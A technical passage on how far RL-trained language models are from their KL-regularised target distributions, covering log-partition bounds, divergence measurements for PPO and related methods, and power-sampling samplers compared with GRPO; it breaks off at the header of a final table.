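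In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) encounter this bias in A*-PO, a training algorithm that estimates $\beta\log Z$ for each prompt from eight reference responses. They prove that the bias shrinks quickly with more draws as long as the reference model's success rate is not too close to zero. For a reward of 0 or 1, $Z = 1 + P(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, where $P$ is that success rate, so the error in $\log\hat Z$ comes from the error in the batch's estimate of $P$. If $P = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the value they use for this estimate, eight draws give an average $\log\hat Z$ of 0.41, while the true value is 0.49. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value they use later in training, the true $\log Z$ is about 998. But 43 per cent of batches contain no correct answer and give an estimate of zero, so the average is more than 400 nats too low.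 Averaging over thousands of prompts doesn't remove the bias, because it has the same sign on every prompt.

### Bounds from both sides

A single exact sample from the target makes it possible to bound $\log Z$ from above as well. Take a batch of $n$ draws from a proposal $q$, replace one randomly chosen member with the exact sample, and compute $\log\hat Z$ as before. Let $Q$ be the distribution of ordinary batches and $R$ the distribution of batches with the replacement. The exact sample is equally likely to be in any position, so

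$$\frac{R(y_1,\ldots,y_n)}{Q(y_1,\ldots,y_n)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi^*(y_i)}{q(y_i)} = \frac{\hat Z}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging under each distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log\hat Z] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|R), \qquad \mathbb{E}_R[\log\hat Z] = \log Z + \mathrm{KL}(R\|Q).$$

KL divergences are never negative, so the first average is at most $\log Z$ and the second is at least $\log Z$. Earlier work established both bounds for weighted batches. Zhao and colleagues extended the upper bound to twisted sequential Monte Carlo, in which one particle follows the exact sample token by token and resampling always keeps it. Both bounds approach $\log Z$ as the number of draws or particles grows.

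In the four-response example, with the reference model as the proposal, the bounds and the resulting estimates of the reference model's own policy-to-target KL are:

| Draws per batch | Lower bound on $\log Z$ | Upper bound on $\log Z$ | Policy-to-target KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.120 | −1.595 | 0 to 0.526 |
| 2 | −2.016 | −1.709 | 0.104 to 0.411 |
| 10 | −1.909 | −1.832 | 0.211 to 0.289 |
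| 100 | −1.875 | −1.867 | 0.245 to 0.254 |
| True value | −1.871 | −1.871 | 0.249 |

These are averages over many batches. *Open CDLM* warns that individual runs may not bracket the true value, and in this example they often don't. With ten draws, about 40 per cent of ordinary batches give an estimate above $\log Z$, mostly because they happen to contain *ad*.

The gap between the bounds also reveals omissions that the effective sample size misses. For batches of 100 draws from the policy that produces *ad* only once in a thousand responses, the bounds average −2.00 and −1.69, a gap of 0.31 nats, compared with 0.008 when the reference model is the proposal. The upper bound exposes the omission because nearly a quarter of the exact target samples are *ad*, and each has a very large weight.

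The gap also limits how far the sampler can be from the target. Soft best-of-n, or its equivalent for another proposal, picks one member of an ordinary batch with probability proportional to its weight. The same step applied to a batch from $R$ returns an exact target sample. Applying this step to both batch distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the gap is at least the sum of the two KL divergences between the sampler's output distribution and the target, one in each direction.

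Without exact samples, only the lower bound is available. A large estimated policy-to-target KL is still good evidence that the policy is far from the target, because the bias can only lower the estimate. For the same reason, a small estimate is not evidence that the policy is close.

### A protocol

The following steps measure a policy on one prompt:

1. Fix the reference model, the judge, $\beta$ and the maximum response length. Compute the policy's probabilities with the same temperature and token restrictions used to sample from it.
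2. Collect exact target samples by rejection sampling.
3. Choose a proposal. Average $\log\hat Z$ over many ordinary batches for the lower bound, and over many batches containing an exact sample for the upper bound. Increase the batch size until the gap is small compared with the divergence of interest, then take the midpoint as $\log Z$.
4. Draw responses from the policy, average $\log\pi(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \log w(y)$, and add $\log Z$. The result is the policy-to-target KL.
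5. Average $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log w(y) - \log\pi(y)$ over the exact samples and subtract $\log Z$. The result is the target-to-policy KL.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the untrained reference model as the policy, which shows how much of the original distance training has removed.

If the policy in the four-response example is the reference model itself, the two reference terms in step 4 cancel, leaving the average of $-\log w(y)$, which is 2.120. Adding $\log Z = -1.871$ gives 0.249 nats. In step 5, the average of $\log w(y)$ over target samples is $-1.595$, and subtracting $\log Z$ gives 0.276 nats. With 2,000 samples from each distribution and an accurate $\log Z$, both estimates have 95 per cent confidence intervals of about ±0.03 nats.

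Repeating the procedure on many prompts and averaging the results gives an estimate for a whole training set. Rejection sampling is practical only on some of these prompts, usually those where the reference model already does fairly well, so the average may leave out the prompts where the policy is furthest from the target.

Step 4 requires the probability of each output, which a trained network can compute in one pass. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for sampling rare behaviours of language models, also requires every submitted sampler to compute the probability of any response. Sequential Monte Carlo cannot compute this probability, because the same output can come from countless batches. Loula and colleagues therefore judge such samplers by the average of $\log\hat Z$.

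When only a few responses are possible, sampling is unnecessary. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained a Llama 3.1 model on multiple-choice questions and rescaled its probabilities over the permitted answers, so the average reward and the KL penalty were finite sums that they could compute and differentiate exactly. Summing over the same answers would also give $\log Z$ and both divergences exactly.

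### Measurements on small models

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used their bounds to compare PPO with five other methods. Four of these train a twist function and sample one response from the twist-induced proposal. The fifth, *distributional policy gradient* (DPG), minimises the target-to-policy KL by training a policy to give high probability to samples from the target. This is closer to supervised learning than to reward maximisation, despite the method's name. When exact target samples are unavailable, DPG uses reweighted samples.

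There were three tasks, all with $\beta = 1$. In the first, the small TinyStories model generated 20 tokens, and the weight was a classifier's probability that the text was toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium, with about 350 million parameters, generated 10 tokens after "I bought this", and the weight was the probability that the text was a one-star review. The third was the 15-token infilling task, where the weight was TinyStories' own likelihood of the given ending.

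Each cell gives the policy-to-target KL followed by the target-to-policy KL, in nats:

| Method | Toxic stories | Reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.37, 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.27, 4.90 |
| Contrastive twist | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.93, 8.87 |
| SIXO twist | 1.71, 1.98 | 0.73, 0.59 | 20.34, 7.43 |
| Soft Q-learning twist | 1.52, 1.42 | 0.94, 0.81 | 31.35, 14.96 |
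| FUDGE twist | 3.24, 2.00 | 1.01, 0.77 | 60.93, 19.85 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest policy-to-target KL and the contrastive twist had the lowest target-to-policy KL, which matches what each method minimises. On reviews, the contrastive twist was best in both directions. PPO's results there varied considerably between training runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.31 and ±0.20. On infilling, DPG was best in both directions by a wide margin.

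For the first two tasks, Zhao and colleagues estimated $\log Z$ from batches of 500 draws and each divergence from 2,000 responses. Those averages were accurate to within about 0.1 nats. For infilling, they used one policy response and one exact sample for each of 2,000 endings, and the estimates were accurate to within about 0.2 to 0.3 nats. They used the same $\log Z$ for every method within a task, so an error in it would shift every result in a column by the same amount and leave the differences between methods unchanged.

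The tables don't include the untrained models, so they don't show how much of the gap training closed. PPO's 0.98 nats on toxic stories could be what remained after training closed most of a large gap, or it could be most of a gap that was small to begin with. The outputs were also short. PPO's infilling result is about 1.3 nats per token, and if that rate held over several hundred tokens, the policy would be hundreds of nats from its target.

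### Where the distance lies

For rewards of 0 and 1, the policy-to-target KL has three parts. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy and $a^*$ the target's. Let a plus sign mark a distribution restricted to correct responses, and a minus sign one restricted to wrong responses. Within each group every response has the same weight, so the target keeps the reference model's proportions, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(a\|a^*) + a\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi_{\text{ref}}^+) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|\pi_{\text{ref}}^-),$$

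where $\mathrm{KL}(a\|a^*)$ compares two coin tosses that come up correct with those probabilities.

Tan and Hong prove that the target-to-policy KL reduces to a comparison of two accuracies, but only for policies that keep the reference model's proportions within each group, which a real policy may not do. Suppose the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time and divides those answers equally among ten correct solutions. At $\beta = 1$ the target is right 23 per cent of the time. A policy with the same accuracy that gives the same solution whenever it is right has a policy-to-target KL of 0.53 nats. Its target-to-policy KL is infinite, because it never gives the other nine correct solutions.

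*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) penalises only the drift among correct responses, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi_{\text{ref}}^+)$, instead of the whole divergence from the reference model. On mathematics problems, this gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. This term is also useful as a measurement, because any gain in accuracy moves the policy away from the reference model, and the ordinary KL doesn't distinguish that movement from lost variety.

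### Causes of a shortfall

A policy may be far from the target because it needs more training. Zhao and colleagues' DPG policy for toxic stories ended 1.09 nats from the target after the full run, but 2.35 nats away after a shorter run with the same network. Using exact target samples instead of reweighted ones cut the shorter run's final distance to 1.51 nats, but exact samples were so slow to collect that the reweighted version made more progress in the same computing time.

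A network may also be unable to represent the target. When Zhao and colleagues trained only a new final linear layer on top of the reference model, they got worse results than with larger additions and attributed the difference to limited capacity. For infilling, a complete second transformer did much better than any smaller addition.

If the network cannot match the target exactly, minimising the policy-to-target KL can favour a policy that concentrates on a few responses, as in Dymetman's five-response example. If the network can match the target, both divergences are zero at the same policy, so neither favours dropping responses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that GRPO and similar methods minimise the policy-to-target KL. FlowRL also minimises it, although it learns an estimate of $Z$ and trains towards an explicit target. An explicit target therefore does not prevent this concentration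 if the loss still averages over the policy's own samples.

The training procedure may also optimize something other than the stated objective. Many recent developers set the penalty to zero. The GRPO experiments in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) do this, following a published recipe called DAPO. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without the penalty, a model's output becomes less varied throughout training. A policy trained without the penalty may end far from $\pi^*$ because $\pi^*$ was never the target of its training.

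Other procedures penalize divergence from a policy that changes during training. The GRPO experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) train from scratch and so have no reference model. They penalize divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch. The penalty steadied training, which collapsed under sparse rewards without it. But if each round reached its optimum, it would multiply the policy by another factor of $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. A run of $k$ such rounds starting from a reference model would lead to the target for a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the four-response example, ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ would put more than 99.99 per cent of the probability on *ad*.

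Some departures are smaller or harder to notice. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, which in effect gives each prompt its own $\beta$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that GRPO also estimates its KL term from an older policy's samples without the importance weight that corrects for the mismatch. Methods that define a separate target for each token have the same problem as the step-wise product because, according to *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), the token-level targets multiply to the whole-response target only if their accumulated rescaling factors are the same for every response. Brantley and colleagues estimate $\log Z$ at one value of $\beta$ and train with another, so no policy can bring their loss to zero on every response.

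PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, within one round. Its effect on the final policy is hard to isolate. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tested a version of PPO without clipping that penalised divergence from both the reference model and the previous policy. The average reward rose from 9.07 to 9.52, but removing clipping may not explain the whole gain because the penalty was changed at the same time.

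Narrow output is not by itself a symptom of any of these problems, since under a weak penalty the target is narrow too.

### What the comparison with DPG rules out

Comparing PPO with DPG can separate these causes only if the networks are the same. So on each task, Zhao and colleagues gave every method a network with the same design and initial parameter values, and added its output to the reference model's log-probabilities.

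On infilling, the policy-to-target KL was 19.37 nats for PPO and 13.27 nats for DPG. The network can represent the DPG policy, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the 6.1-nat gap. The fact that policy-to-target KL favours policies with few modes cannot explain it either, because the DPG policy scores better on that same divergence. PPO therefore did not find the best policy available to the network under its own objective, which would have scored 13.27 nats or lower. The difference in target-to-policy KL, 14.07 nats for PPO against 4.90 for DPG, would not have supported this conclusion, because a method that concentrates on few modes could score badly on that measure even with perfect optimisation.

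The remaining explanations are insufficient optimisation or a departure from the objective. PPO had to find suitable text by trial and error, while DPG learned from exact samples, which are readily available in this task. PPO also used clipping and took four gradient steps on each batch, a number that Zhao and colleagues did not tune. They gave all methods the same number of samples, so a longer run might have closed the gap. Running PPO for longer, with and without clipping, would help distinguish these explanations.

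The gap between PPO and DPG remained in a much easier version of the task, with two tokens to fill in and one token to follow, so length alone doesn't explain it. PPO scored 0.52 and 1.09 nats, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for DPG.

The comparison does not explain DPG's own 13.27 nats, which may be due to the limits of the network, unfinished training, or the fact that DPG minimises the other divergence.

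The same argument applies to reviews, with the contrastive twist in place of DPG. The twist-induced proposal came within 0.55 nats of the target, so about half of PPO's 1.04 nats was avoidable with the same network. On toxic stories, PPO did best by the measure it optimizes, so neither comparison rules anything out. Its target-to-policy KL was higher than DPG's, at 1.32 nats compared with 1.12, as would be expected if PPO concentrated on a few modes.

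### Larger models

Hardly anyone has published measurements of how far a larger PPO or GRPO policy is from its exact target. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) comes closest. It uses 10,000 reference responses per prompt to estimate the highest average reward attainable at each KL divergence from the reference model, and plots trained policies against the resulting curve. Policies trained with GRPO, PPO and DPO all fell substantially below this curve at every KL tested, while best-of-n was close to it.

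Each point on the curve is the target for some value of $\beta$, so these gaps in reward can be converted to distances from the target. If a policy has the same KL from the reference model as the target but its reward is lower by $\varepsilon$, it is $\varepsilon/\beta$ nats from the target, as with best-of-n. At $\beta = 0.01$, a reward gap of 0.05 corresponds to 5 nats. The curve is least reliable far from the reference model, because reweighting 10,000 draws cannot represent a KL above $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats.

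*Theoretical Limits* attributes the gap to a structural limitation of these training methods. The plot alone can't establish that, because an undertrained policy would also fall below the curve. The paper also cites work in which recalibrating the reward closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. If that result holds generally, much of the shortfall comes from how developers train the networks, not from what the networks can represent.

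Most other studies report the KL from the reference model, which on its own doesn't give the distance to the target. Brantley and colleagues report it for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After training on competition mathematics, their 7-billion-parameter GRPO model answered 73.2 per cent of a 500-question test correctly and had a KL of 0.172. A*-PO reached 76.2 per cent with a KL of 0.078. Taken at face value, these figures put A*-PO closer to the target at any $\beta$, because it is better on both terms of the objective. At $\beta = 0.001$, the three-point difference in accuracy alone corresponds to 30 nats of policy-to-target KL. But three points is within the sampling error of a 500-question test, and neither figure shows how far A*-PO itself remains from the target.

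## Whether sampling can replace reinforcement learning: a model as its own judge

When the reference model is its own judge, the target is the power distribution $\pi_\alpha(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\alpha/Z_\alpha$, with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. Most experiments use $\alpha = 4$ ($\beta = 1/3$). Sampling from this target requires no second model, correct answers or training, so success would be a strong argument that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. In 2025, a sampler aimed at this target scored almost as well on mathematics as models trained by reinforcement learning, and better on programming. The gains over ordinary sampling have held up on several benchmarks, but sampling from the power distribution does not explain them, because the samplers do not reach that distribution and simple selection recovers most of the gains. Better-trained models also score about 10 points higher than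 the samplers.

### The sharpening argument

The argument against training is that reinforcement learning mostly *sharpens* a model, making responses that were already likely even likelier. On this view, samplers can draw from a sharpened distribution directly, and they match trained models on reasoning when they do. If so, training adds little that a better sampler could not get from the original model.

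The main evidence for the first step is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Aayush Karan and Yilun Du cite studies in which trained models solve more problems than the original models at $k = 1$ but fewer at large $k$. They also found that responses from a model trained with GRPO cluster where the original model's likelihood is highest. The pass@k evidence is mixed, however. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that a trained 4-billion-parameter model still solved more of MATH-500 than the original within 16 attempts, 94.7 per cent compared with 82.9. Tomihari and Sato cite a study in which a model given prolonged reinforcement learning outperformed the original even at large $k$.

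"Sharpening" can also mean either that training reweights responses the reference model can already produce or, more narrowly, that the weights follow the model's own likelihood. Every target of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)/Z$ fits the broader claim, including the target for a reward based on correct answers. Finding a trained model's solutions among the reference model's samples therefore supports the broader claim but doesn't show that the narrower one is true. The power distribution could stand in for the trained model only if the narrower claim were true.

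### The Metropolis–Hastings sampler

Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to revise a single response $y$ repeatedly:

1. Pick a position in $y$ uniformly at random.
2. Keep the text before it and regenerate the rest from a proposal $q$, giving a new response $y'$.
3. Switch to $y'$ with probability
$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')^\alpha\, q(y\mid y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\alpha\, q(y'\mid y)}\right),$$
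and otherwise keep $y$.

The unknown $Z_\alpha$ cancels from the ratio. If the proposal can eventually reach every response, then with enough steps the response follows the power distribution, whatever the starting text.

The proposal distribution is the reference model at temperature $1/\alpha$. For texts of equal length, the acceptance ratio is then the product of the rescaling terms $L(h) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h)^\alpha$ over the new text, divided by the same product over the old text. Each $L(h)$ is close to 1 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token, so the rule favours continuations where the probability stays concentrated in this way.

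In the earlier example with $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling starts with *a* 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the power distribution. $L$ is 0.25 after *a*, which has four equally likely continuations, and 1 after *b*, which has only one. The sampler therefore accepts every proposed switch from *a* to *b* but only a quarter of those from *b* to *a*. After ten steps from a low-temperature draw, the share of *a* falls to 38 per cent.

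Long responses are much harder to sample, because the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with length. Karan and Du therefore build the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, they run ten steps on the whole text so far. Each step regenerates half of the current text on average, so a response of $T$ tokens with blocks of size $B$ and $N$ steps per block requires generating about $NT^2/(4B)$ tokens. For their average response of 679 tokens, this is 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling generates.

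They compare this computation with that of one GRPO pass over the same number of problems, with eight responses per problem. But a developer has to train the model only once, while the sampler needs extra computation for every response.

### Scores against GRPO

Karan and Du compared their sampler with GRPO models trained on the MATH training problems. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on MATH-500, then on HumanEval (164 Python programming tasks), then on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions):

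| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6, 32.9, 27.8 | 49.8, 32.9, 27.8 | 40.0, 21.3, 27.3 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 69.0, 51.2, 35.3 | 62.8, 52.4, 30.3 | 47.8, 58.5, 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8, 57.3, 38.9 | 70.6, 62.2, 31.8 | 50.8, 73.2, 36.4 |
| GRPO | 78.5, 53.7, 39.9 | 74.0, 56.1, 35.4 | 40.6, 13.4, 35.9 |

On the two Qwen models, GRPO beats power sampling by three to four points in mathematics, which it was trained on, but trails by four to six in programming. Power sampling's largest lead, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi, is due more to the weakness of the GRPO model than to the strength of the sampler. GRPO training barely changed Phi's mathematics score and cut its programming score from 21.3 to 13.4, so the trained model is a poor benchmark for what reinforcement learning can do.

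The programming scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, almost twice Karan and Du's figure. On those numbers, the base model needs no special sampler to outscore the GRPO model, for which both papers report 56.1 per cent.

Power sampling does better than GRPO when a user takes several attempts. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Azizi and colleagues found that power sampling's pass@k kept rising to about 98 per cent at $k = 16$, while GRPO's levelled off near 90 per cent.

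### Faster samplers and distillation

Three 2026 papers tried to make power sampling more efficient. Power-SMC, by Azizi and colleagues, uses sequential Monte Carlo to sample from the power distribution. It extends 64 particles in parallel at temperature $1/\alpha$, multiplies each particle's weight by $L$ at every token, and checks every 64 tokens whether to resample. The $L$ factors are the same rescaling terms that determine acceptance in the Metropolis–Hastings sampler.

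When prefix likelihoods serve as the twist, the twist-induced proposal is to sample at low temperature. The particles' weights still become unequal, because some particles go through passages where the model is less certain. To slow this down, Azizi and colleagues raise the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens and update the weights so that the final target stays the same. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gradual increase raised accuracy by 2.2 points, and turning off resampling lowered it by 3.6 points.

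*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates the factor that low-temperature sampling leaves out, $\zeta(v) = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid hv)^\alpha$ for a candidate token $v$ after text $h$, by averaging $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid hv)^{\alpha-1}$ over sampled continuations $z$, called rollouts. In practice the method looks ahead over blocks of tokens, with eight candidates and eight rollouts for each. The resulting token probabilities have a bias of order $1/M$ for $M$ rollouts. A jackknife correction, which combines the full estimate with estimates that each leave out one rollout, reduces this to order $1/M^2$. Omitting the correction lowered scores by about four points on average.

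Azizi and colleagues collected the following accuracies on MATH-500, with running times relative to ordinary sampling. The times for the rollout method come from its own paper.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Time | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 1 | 49.6 | 1 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 62.8 | 1.2 | 69.0 | 1.0 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6 | 28.3 | 74.8 | 18.2 |
| Rollouts | 70.8 | 2.5–3.5 | 75.8 | 2.5–3.5 |
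| Power-SMC | 71.5 | 1.6 | 76.1 | 1.5 |

Power-SMC is fast because a graphics processor can extend 64 particles at once, whereas each Metropolis–Hastings step has to wait for the previous one. It still generates up to 64 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, compared with 8.8 times for Karan and Du's sampler. A single user with an idle processor gets a quick answer, but on a busy server the extra tokens use capacity that could serve other requests.

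*Scalable Power Sampling* also tried its sampler on a model already trained with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 49.2 to 50.2 per cent on MATH-500 and by about three points on each of the other two benchmarks. The paper takes these small gains as a sign that GRPO had already done most of the sharpening. However, majority voting beat both power samplers on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the same paper. Taking the most common final answer among 16 ordinary responses reached 78.9 per cent, about level with GRPO's 78.5. Like power sampling, majority voting uses no correct answers, but it does not try to sample from the power distribution.

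Tomihari and Sato move the sampling computation from inference to training. Their *power self-distillation* runs the Metropolis–Hastings sampler on 500 training problems, then fine-tunes the model on the samples with supervised learning. If the samples were exact, this would minimise the target-to-policy KL, with the power distribution as the target. For each combination of model and dataset, generating the samples took more than a day on one A100 processor, and fine-tuning took less than an hour.

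On MATH-500, distillation raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score with ordinary sampling from 50.8 to 64.3 per cent. A perfect copy of the sampler would have matched its 71.4 per cent. Lowering the distilled model's temperature to 1/4 raised the score to 72.2, but the output then no longer followed the distribution the model had learned. Distillation can therefore match the sampler's accuracy with only the compute of ordinary decoding, but it means going back to training a policy.

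### Selection explains most of the gain

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss challenge the second step of the argument in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling*, which appeared in October 2026. They conclude that all three samplers mainly keep likely text and discard the rest.

In the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, two versions of a passage often differ by tens of nats in log-likelihood. At $\alpha = 4$ the low-temperature proposal is almost deterministic, so its terms in the acceptance ratio stay close to 1 and acceptance depends mainly on the likelihoods. A version whose log-likelihood is only 3 nats lower is accepted with probability $e^{-12}$, or about six in a million. The acceptance rule is correct, but a chain that almost never accepts a less likely version stays near the first local maximum it reaches. Talwar and colleagues found that, over 400 steps, chains stagnated more as $\alpha$ rose.

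Rollouts have a related problem. With $\alpha = 4$, each rollout contributes its probability cubed, so a 5-nat difference in log-likelihood between two rollouts becomes a factor of about 3 million. The most likely rollout determines the average, and the method in effect picks the token whose sampled continuation happened to have the highest likelihood.

In a test of Power-SMC with 64 particles, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of a reset. By the end, the particles had six distinct beginnings among them. On one MATH-500 problem, the likelihoods of Power-SMC's samples hardly changed as $\alpha$ rose from 1.5 to 4, although samples from the power distribution should become likelier as $\alpha$ rises.

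Samples within one run can share a beginning even if separate runs produce the right distribution, so the weak response to $\alpha$ is stronger evidence of error, though it comes from a single problem. It also weakens an inference by Azizi and colleagues, who took the nearly identical pass@k curves of Power-SMC and Metropolis–Hastings as confirmation that both sample from the same target. Both methods start from the same low-temperature proposal, so their curves could also match because both miss the target in similar ways.

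Talwar and colleagues then compared Power-SMC with plain selection. Two versions draw 16 low-temperature responses and keep the one with the highest likelihood under the original model, either in total or averaged per token. A third selects during generation, keeping the four likeliest of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens and copying them. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500, then GPQA:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
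|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1, 31.4 | 75.4, 35.1 | 41.7, 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6, 31.9 | 76.9, 35.8 | 46.6, 28.0 |
| Best of 16, total | 62.6, 32.2 | 75.9, 36.5 | 43.8, 28.6 |
| Best of 16, average | 67.2, 32.2 | 77.0, 36.5 | 43.8, 28.7 |
| Selection every 64 tokens | 70.0, 29.7 | 76.9, 32.6 | 45.6, 26.5 |

Selection during generation comes within one percentage point of Power-SMC on MATH-500 for every model, but it does worse on GPQA. Choosing by average likelihood slightly beats Power-SMC on GPQA, where one point is only two questions, but scores about three points lower in two of the three mathematics comparisons. No single selection rule matches Power-SMC everywhere, so the results suggest that selection provides most of the gain, but not all of it.

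In the best-of-16 rows, selecting by total likelihood, which the power distribution rewards, gave Qwen2.5-7B no improvement over low temperature in mathematics. Selecting by average likelihood gained four points, although this criterion no longer corresponds to the power distribution.

Tomihari and Sato's results support the same conclusion. Choosing whichever of four low-temperature responses had the highest average likelihood scored 75.6 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 71.4 per cent for a single power-sampled response, which uses about twice as many tokens.

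Better samplers may still get closer to the power distribution. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that Metropolis–Hastings progresses slowly because it chooses positions uniformly. They argue that the power distribution differs from the original model mainly at a few clustered positions where the next token is uncertain, so they concentrate the revisions there. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* runs a second chain with a lower exponent, which moves more freely, and periodically proposes that the two chains swap texts. Both methods address a chain that is stuck, but they leave open whether the power distribution's responses are desirable.

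### Training towards the power distribution

To test that directly, Talwar and colleagues trained a model towards the power distribution by reinforcement learning. Their method, Power-RLOO, minimises the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(y) - \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha) - \log Z_\alpha.$$

This is the KL-penalised objective with the model as its own judge, up to sign and scale. At each token, the training signal is the cost of the rest of the response minus the average cost for the other responses in the batch. The model starts from low-temperature sampling, so training only has to supply the factor $\zeta$. Training updated a small set of added weights for 200 steps at each of $\alpha = 1.5$, 2, 3 and 4.

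On the same MATH-500 problem, the likelihood of Power-RLOO's samples rose with the exponent $\alpha$, as it should, so it followed $\alpha$ better than Power-SMC. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, Power-RLOO scored 78.4 per cent on MATH-500 and 41.0 per cent on GPQA, compared with 76.9 and 35.8 for Power-SMC. With Phi, it scored 43.6 per cent on MATH-500, three points below Power-SMC. If Power-RLOO approximated the power distribution more closely with both models, the closer approximation improved results for Qwen but not for Phi.

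The loss measures the policy's distance from its target only up to the unknown $\log Z_\alpha$, although Talwar and colleagues present it as a direct measure. It can show progress at a fixed $\alpha$, but not how much distance remains. In the two-token example with $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling has a loss of 1.61, of which only 0.23 nats is distance. For long solutions, nobody knows how much of the loss is distance, because rejection sampling cannot supply the exact samples needed to bound $\log Z_\alpha$ from above.

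On the base model Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed to very short answers, and Talwar and colleagues report no score. They blame the target, since every additional token lowers a response's total likelihood. Published figures for the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B show how strong this effect can be. Karan and Du's power-sampled responses to MATH-500 averaged 679 tokens, and Tomihari and Sato measured an average log-likelihood of $-0.077$ nats per token with the same sampler and benchmark. A typical response therefore has a probability of about $e^{-52}$. All responses with at most that probability have a combined weight in the power distribution of

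$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^4 \le \left(e^{-52}\right)^3\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \le e^{-156}.$$

One short reply with probability $p$ has weight $p^4$, so it outweighs all the long solutions together if $p$ is above $e^{-39}$, or about one in $10^{17}$. Almost any language model gives some empty or one-word reply a higher probability than that. So on a typical problem, the exact power distribution at $\alpha = 4$ would hardly ever produce the long solutions credited to the samplers. The samplers almost never propose a short reply because a temperature of 1/4 makes unlikely endings far rarer.

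Karan and Du observed that their sampler's responses were longer on average than the original model's 600 tokens and close to GRPO's 671. They presented this as a similarity to reinforcement learning, but it is also evidence that the sampler was far from its target.

A separate experiment supports the explanation based on length. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to maximise the likelihood of its responses under the original model, with no KL penalty, so the optimum was the single most likely response. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.5 per cent at the best checkpoint but 19.6 per cent at the end of training. When they left the end-of-string token out of the likelihood, which removed the incentive to stop early, final accuracy was 60.0 per cent. Training towards the power distribution was similarly unstable.

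Talwar and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned Qwen model avoided the collapse because its earlier training had taught it how long an answer should be. Power-RLOO may also never have sampled the short replies. It learns only from responses it generates, and a reply with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a few hundred training steps, however much weight the target gives it. The 78.4 per cent may therefore come from a policy that improved on its starting point but remained far from the power distribution.

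With milder sharpening ($\alpha = 1.5$), Power-RLOO solved more MATH-500 problems than the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when both had many attempts. Larger exponents reduced the number solved. Talwar and colleagues conclude that mild sharpening can bring out solutions that the model can produce but rarely does.

### Stronger trained models

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim that power sampling matches trained models. They trained three models with GRPO on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems and ran Karan and Du's sampler on the originals. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500:

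| Model | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
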